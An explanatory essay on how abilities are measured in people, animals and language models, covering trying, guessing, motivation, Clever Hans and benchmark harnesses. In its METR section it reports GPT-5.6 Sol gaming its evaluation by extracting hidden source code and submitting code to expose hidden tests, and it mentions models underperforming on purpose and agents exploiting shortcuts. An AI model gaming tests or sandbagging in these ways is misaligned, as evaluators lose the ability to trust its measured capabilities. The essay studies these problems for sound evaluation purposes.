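Suppose one pianist gets through a piece in nine of every ten situations in which she intends to, at a quality of 0.5 out of 1. Another gets through it in five of every ten, at a quality of 1. Situations without a performance count as 0, so their average qualities are 4.5/10 = 0.45 and 5/10 = 0.5. If only average quality matters (m = 0, n = 1), the second pianist is better, by 0.5 to 0.45. If average quality and how often she gets through the piece matter equally (m = n = 0.5), the first is better, by 0.675 to 0.5. Jaster offers this only as a toy model of how people grade abilities.

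She isn't concerned with measuring machine intelligence, but we can set the part of her model about quality beside Legg and Hutter's formula:

```
Legg and Hutter:   sum over all environments of
                   weight × reward earned

Jaster:            sum of the quality achieved in the relevant
                   situations in which she intends the act
                   -------------------------------------------
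                   number of those situations
```

Legg and Hutter's measure and Jaster's both add up successes over a range of possible circumstances. Legg and Hutter fix the range and the weights in advance, whereas Jaster lets the context select the relevant situations. More importantly, Jaster counts only situations in which the agent intends the act. Suppose the child faces ten puzzles, attempts six, solves five and doodles through the other four. She scores 5/10 = 0.5 if we count all ten equally, and 5/6 ≈ 0.83 if we count only those she meant to solve. The higher figure may overstate her ability if she attempted only the puzzles that looked easy. To estimate her modal success rate, we would need to know how she would have done on the other four had she tried them.

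### Does one success show an ability?

Mandelkern objects to any account on which ability requires a high rate of success. His example is a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. She will throw at three o'clock. If ability requires substantial control, the probability that she will be able to hit the bullseye then is 0. But when Mandelkern asks people what the chance is that she will be able to hit it, they answer 0.1 per cent.

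The chance that she is able to hit the bullseye seems to differ from the chance that she will hit it. Mandelkern tests this by supposing that she has only a 50 per cent chance of throwing at all. The chance of a hit falls to 0.05 per cent, but the chance that she is able to hit the bullseye still seems to be 0.1 per cent. He concludes that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion, however lucky the success. His evidence is his own judgement and informal polling, so a larger survey might give different results.

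Even if Mandelkern is right, testers can't infer much from a lucky success. He agrees that doing something once doesn't show a general ability to do it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny wrote that he could never remember whether "seize" follows the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed and was right half the time. On Mandelkern's view, Kenny was able to spell the word each time he guessed correctly. But a teacher who sets a spelling test wants to know whether a pupil can spell the word in general, and Jaster's success rate is more useful for that.

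### When does a language model try?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the conditional analysis to language models. They think most researchers assume that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions, such as when given a suitable prompt. They argue that this isn't enough, because even reliable success can be a coincidence.

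They imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts a large collection of vases into genuine Ming vases and forgeries. He may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels. Or he may be sorting them by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Neither would show that he can detect forgeries. Researchers have found both problems in language models. BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking whether the sentences shared words. It did worse on examples designed to make the shortcuts fail. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

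Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying:

```
A model can do X  =  there are some background conditions in
                     which the following reliably holds:
                     if its output is best explained as
                     directed at doing X, it does X
```

In their sense, a model "tries" to add if the hypothesis that it is adding explains its output better than other hypotheses do. This doesn't assume that the model is an agent or has a will. To test whether a model is trying to add, they propose changing the question. The output should change if the change matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't.

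Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when we replace 23 with 24, and still answer 57 when we write "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that isn't trying to add could also be right about 23 + 34. If the prompt had told it to output 57 whatever the question was, it would still answer 57 after we changed the numbers. If the prompt had told it to pick a random number between 50 and 60, it might be right by luck, but rewording the question would probably change its answer.

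The test allows for failed attempts. A model that always gives a total one too high will answer 58, then 59 when we raise one of the numbers, and 58 again when we only reword the question. It passes both parts of the test, so we would record a sincere attempt with a systematic error. But a model that computed the right total and deliberately added one would behave in the same way. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't always settle which explanation is best, and suggest that researchers may have to examine the model's internal representations. The test is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the text matters.

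### Counting only the attempts

To evaluate a model in this way, a tester asks it many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that weren't attempts and calculates the success rate among the rest. The model has the ability if that rate is high enough under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right. Its ordinary score is 36 per cent, but its success rate when it tries is 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on such a figure if the model attempts only a narrow range of questions. As with the child's six puzzles, the 40 may have been the easy ones.

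They set no single threshold for reliability. We might expect a model that adds to be right nearly every time, but worry about one that produces hate speech even once. The test questions should also resemble those the model will meet in use. If it will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain many of them. Even a model that has memorised every question it will face can have an ability in that setting, just as Kevin could work for an auctioneer who only handled vases Kevin had seen.

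Counting attempts separately also helps explain what training does. Developers often train models to give replies that people prefer, which makes the models refuse many harmful requests. Suppose a model attempts 90 out of 100 such requests before this training and succeeds in 72, but attempts only 5 afterwards and succeeds in 4. Its overall success rate falls from 72 to 4 per cent, but its success rate when it tries stays at 80 per cent. Harding and Sharadin think roughly this happens for most abilities, because the training changes the model relatively little and a clever prompt or a small amount of further training can undo its effect. Similarly, worked examples in a prompt may get a model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

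If the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, we would want to say that it had lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, which is the problem of the red sweets again. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing the idea of practically available actions. For a model that only writes text, they measure an action's availability by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as that action. This avoids Kittle's circle, because a probability isn't a further claim about what the model can do. But the probability depends on the prompt, so a model may seem never to try only because nobody has found the right prompt.

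### Fair comparisons

It may seem fair to give every model the same prompt. Liang and colleagues did this in HELM, a framework for comparing language models, on the ground that prompts belong to the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin disagree, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 70 | 60 |
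| Second model | 50 | 80 |

With prompt 1, the first model scores 20 points higher. When each model is given the prompt that suits it, the second scores 80 and the first 70. Kittle gives a human parallel in which Mary and Marty can both memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but Mary can do it only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Testing both in silence would give them equal conditions, but neither could do it, so we would not learn which has the better memory.

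A tester could choose a prompt that gives the answer away. Harding and Sharadin exclude this by counting only conditions in which the model is trying to do the task and not, for example, repeating what the prompt says. Testers could still search longer for a good prompt for the model they prefer, so a fair comparison would also need to search about as much for each model and score it on questions that nobody used in the search. HELM's comparison is sensible for someone choosing a model for users who will all write the same plain requests, while Harding and Sharadin's is better for finding out what the models can do.

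### Learning and prediction

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist François Chollet, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practised, rather than by its success at goals. Chollet objects to measuring skill itself because developers can produce almost any amount of skill at one task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. If one student masters a game after 5 rounds and another after 500, their final scores may be equal, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, shows the subject a few pairs of coloured grids. The subject has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

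Chollet's definition explains why memorised answers are poor evidence of intelligence, but a test of learning still needs a subject that tries, because we can observe what someone has learned only when she uses it. A rat may learn its way around a maze while wandering through it, but run straight to the end only once there is food there. A student who sees the rule after two examples but doesn't bother to use it until the twentieth looks like a slow learner. The conditions of the test matter too. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that language models did significantly better on Chollet's corpus when researchers split the input into pieces differently. Harding and Sharadin regard this as a change in the models' performance, not their abilities.

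Measuring prediction seems a more promising way to avoid goals, because a model doesn't have to want anything for its predictions to be scored. Legg and Hutter's measure builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict a sequence from its past, and we could keep the prediction and drop the rewards. For example, we could hide the next word of a text and look at the probability a language model gives to the right one. A probability of 1/2 is 1 bit of surprise and a probability of 1/8 is 3 bits, so a better predictor has a lower average surprise. Some evaluations already read these probabilities from the model instead of asking it for a written answer.

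In this respect, the model resembles the many mindless things that have abilities. Kittle gives the example of the detector at the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists hoped would be able to detect the Higgs boson. He thinks such examples are a problem for the conditional analysis, because a detector can't try. Mandelkern answers that in some of them an unmentioned user does the trying. If a lift has a 70 per cent chance of holding when someone loads it with 3,000 pounds, there seems to be a 70 per cent chance that it is able to carry that weight, and the person loading it is the one who tries. Similarly, a researcher may use a model to try to predict a text.

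This works only if the outputs are purely predictions. Consider a weather forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 0.8. If she says so, her expected surprise is 0.72 bits. If she says 0.5 to avoid blame, it is 1 bit. Honesty gives her the best expected score, but that gives her a reason to be honest only if she cares about the score. A language model trained to refuse certain requests raises a similar difficulty. Its next-word probabilities now also determine how it answers, so a low probability for a correct answer may reflect that training rather than a lack of knowledge.

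## What does a test score show when effort, method or help is in doubt?

A pupil who guesses a right answer gets the same mark as one who works it out, and a pupil who leaves a question blank out of boredom gets the same mark as one who can't answer it. To use the total score as a measure of ability, we have to know which successes came from that ability and which failures came from lacking it.

### Guessing

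Suppose a test has ten questions with four options each, and a candidate picks every answer at random. The probability of getting exactly k answers right is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten, written C(10, k), multiplied by the probability of each such pattern:

```
Pr(k right) = C(10, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(10 − k)

6 right        0.0162
7 right        0.0031
8 right        0.0004
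9 or 10 right  0.00003
               -------
6 or more      0.0197
```

A guesser therefore scores six or more about 2 per cent of the time. The chance that someone who scored six or more was guessing can be much higher, because it also depends on how many candidates guess. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates guess, and the other ten know the subject well enough always to get at least six. We would expect about 1.8 guessers to score six or more along with those ten, so about 15 per cent of the scores of six or more would come from guessing. A high score is also more likely to be luck if it was picked as the best of many. If a laboratory tests 100 programs that only guess, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one gets six or more.

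Repeating the test with new questions soon rules out pure guessing. A guesser has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of scoring six or more out of ten twice in a row, and less than a one in a trillion chance of scoring 60 or more out of 100. Repeating the same ten questions may not help, because a program that always picks the second option will get the same lucky score every time. Even new questions can't rule out a shortcut that keeps working. If the question writer tends to make the right option the longest, a candidate who always picks the longest option will do well on any number of questions.

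Most candidates know some answers and guess the others. If someone knows x of the answers on a ten-question test and guesses the rest from four options each, we expect a score of x + (10 − x)/4. A score of 6 then suggests that x is about 4.7 and that, on average, about 1.3 of the six right answers were lucky guesses, but it can't show which ones.

### Paying people to try harder

Intelligence tests usually offer no reward for doing well, so some people may not do their best. Angela Duckworth, Patrick Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, combined experiments on 46 samples, with 2,008 people in total, in which researchers randomly chose who would get money or another material reward for doing well. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points, and raised them more among people whose scores were low to begin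 with.

Duckworth and colleagues also studied films of 251 boys taking an IQ test. Observers rated how hard each boy seemed to be trying. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, IQ scores predicted the boys' later outcomes less well, especially outcomes outside education such as crime and employment. A test score may therefore predict someone's future partly because it reflects a willingness to work at dull tasks, which makes it useful to an employer but a poorer measure of intelligence.

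Several of the largest effects of rewards on test scores came from the psychologist Stephen Breuning, whom a US government inquiry later found to have committed fraud in his research on drugs. This is a good reason to leave out his experiments on rewards, though it doesn't prove that they were fraudulent too.

For *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (2022), Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac ran new studies with adult volunteers. In three of them, with 3,007 people, those who reported more effort also scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.28. In three others, they randomly offered some of 1,201 people money for good scores. The combined effect was 0.166 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points. None of the three effects was statistically significant by itself, and larger payments didn't lead to larger gains.

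The experiments are better evidence of how effort affects scores, because the correlation could arise from performance affecting effort, or what people say about it. Someone who finds the questions manageable has more reason to keep trying, and someone who has done badly may say afterwards that she wasn't trying. But such experiments measure only the extra effort that money produces. If most volunteers already try about as hard as they can, paying them will make little difference, even though they would score much lower if they stopped trying. Bates and Gignac's findings suggest that lack of effort rarely distorts the scores of adults who volunteer for a test, but they are weaker evidence about bored children or people sent for testing by someone else.

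### Animals that fail

Researchers can't ask an animal how hard it tried. When one species fails a task that another solves, the first may be less intelligent, but it may also be less hungry, dislike the food on offer, see the signals poorly or find the required movement awkward. The psychologist Euan Macphail called these other factors contextual variables, a term he took from another psychologist, M. E. Bitterman. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), Macphail argued that experiments had not established any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans.

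Bitterman proposed that when a fish fails a task, the experimenter should repeat it while systematically varying the fish's hunger, the reward and the signals. Experiments on rats and fish show why this matters. Rats that learn which of two signals brings food, and then have to learn the opposite each time the experimenter swaps the signals, learn faster with each swap. Early experiments found no such improvement in fish, but later ones found it in goldfish under different training conditions. The early failures were therefore evidence about the training conditions, not about what goldfish can learn.

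This makes one success more informative than many failures, provided the success wasn't lucky. It also makes Macphail's view hard to refute, since he can always suggest another untested contextual variable. Testing can sensibly stop when the plausible variables run out. For example, if well-fed and hungry fish fail equally often with every reward they are known to like, motivation becomes a poor explanation.

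### Does a language model use the skills it has?

With a language model, a tester can measure the skills that a task needs separately and then check whether the model uses them. Tom Everitt, Cristina Garbacea and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. In their simulated world of blocks, a model may have to estimate the heights of blocks from unreliable measurements and then choose which ones to stack. They test it on each of these steps alone, calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of those skills, and compare this with how well it actually does:

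```
                     actual score − score of random choices
goal-directedness = ------------------------------------------
                    score its skills predict − score of random choices
```

Suppose that random choices produce a tower of 20 centimetres, and that a model would be expected to build one of 50 given its skills but builds one of 41. Its goal-directedness is (41 − 20)/(50 − 20) = 0.7. A less skilled model that is expected to reach only 30 centimetres, and does, scores 1 because it makes full use of its skills, even though its tower is lower.

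Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most performed worse than their skills predicted. For instance, a model might measure a block many times when it only has to report the height, but just once when it needs the height to build a tower. A model's goal-directedness, or how fully it used its skills towards a goal, was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its task performance.

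Such a shortfall can also come from a missing skill. Doing two things in sequence requires keeping track of the first while doing the second, and the separate tests didn't measure that ability. Everitt and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged or discouraged the models, but these had only a moderate effect. Encouragement may do little to make a model try, or much of the shortfall may have been unrelated to effort. The method is still more useful than the overall score because it shows where to look for the missing skill.

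Models may also underperform deliberately, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions automated monitors that the organisation uses to catch this.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Around 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof. Hans was right too often for it to be luck, and a commission found no evidence of trickery, since he also answered people other than von Osten.

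The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew it and nearly always wrong when nobody in sight did. He also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the tapping and moved their heads when Hans reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement.

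The horse Clever Hans could reliably read people, and this was mistaken for an ability to do arithmetic. He was already trying and succeeding, so repeating the test or offering more carrots would not have exposed the mistake. Pfungst exposed it by removing the cues he suspected Hans was using while keeping the arithmetic the same.

METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, faced a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures models by a "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates this from more than a hundred software tasks.

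METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to judge its final answer.

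METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Which one is used matters a great deal, because the lowest would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

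A made-up example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model has ten runs at each of four lengths of task and cheats mostly on the long ones:

| Length | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If dropped | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
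| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to a half at task lengths between 4 and 16 hours. If we drop the runs with cheating, it falls to a half between 16 and 64 hours, but only four of the longest runs are left. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to a half, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task. Dropping runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

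Each method makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without the loophole. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would never have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model the same credit as if it always would have solved the task honestly. Dropping the runs with cheating assumes, roughly, that the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the other runs. Like Harding and Sharadin's count of attempts, this overrates a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are the easier ones.

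Finding the hidden source code was difficult, and the model didn't do it by luck or accident. Someone worried about break-ins would count it as a success. But METR wanted to know how long a software task the model could complete within the rules, so the question is which successes to attribute to that ability. The best way to find out is to use Pfungst's method of closing the loophole and running the task again. The wording of the instructions also matters, since METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

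METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is indirect, and a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it.

A similar choice arises over failed human attempts. METR sets the length of a task by averaging the times of people who completed it, ignoring those who tried and failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The time horizons take to double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that lengthens every model's horizon by about the same proportion has little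 effect on the doubling time. Cheating can distort the doubling time because some models cheat more than others.

METR changed its tests in November 2026. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. When people judge the work, there are no hidden automatic tests for a model to extract, but the score depends on how good the judges are.

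### Whose score is it?

A language model by itself only takes in text and scores what might come next. To play a game, it needs a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes its moves back and determines what information it can keep from one move to the next. Changing the harness can change the model's score in the game a great deal, even if the model stays the same.

The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out both the goal and how to reach it. A player may fail because it pursued the wrong goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

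With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, including reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons:

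| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores come from different settings. The gap between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness is 36 percentage points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

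The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game. But if the model works out a rule and doesn't write it down, it may have to work the rule out again. Some of its failures may therefore come from poor notes rather than a failure to understand the game. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a direct comparison between developers, and because ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games in these conditions. One can accept the first reason and still doubt the second, since people don't have to write down everything they want to remember between moves, and it is hard to see why general intelligence should require it.

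Each score measures Astra together with a harness, and how much of it we can attribute to Astra alone depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be just the function that scores possible next pieces of text. They count everything else as background conditions, including the program that splits text into pieces and the rule for choosing among the scored pieces. For a model to have an ability, they require reliable success under only one set of conditions, so the 99.9 per cent would be good evidence of what Astra can do, and the 62.7 per cent would show that it does less well under other conditions.

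This is convincing only if the harness doesn't solve the games itself. We can check this by putting a different model in a similar harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described how GPT-5.6 Sol performed with a harness that also kept its reasoning and compressed conversations. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with this harness. Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness, according to TNW. If the tripling applied to that figure, the new score would be about 23 per cent, still far below Astra's. The harness seems to have let both models use more of their abilities, but it can't have accounted for most of Astra's success.

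Many reports misused these figures by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, and TNW admits that its own report did. The comparison credits Astra with the effects of a harness that Sol didn't have. With both on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large difference. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes scores from both harnesses.

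Running agents in a common harness makes shortcuts easier to look for, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2025. The leaderboard runs different systems in one harness and automatically analyses the records of what they did, because agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores and most evaluations seldom detect this.

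Help also matters in comparisons with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, paying them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed, which gave them a reason to try. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. That median covers only people who completed the level, which if anything makes the human standard harder to beat.

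In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats these performances as the joint work of the model and its tools, because its human players could not run code and had no scratch pad. But Astra wrote the programs during the game, so only the means of running them came from outside. To find out how much that help mattered, testers could give human programmers the same games and let them write and run code too.
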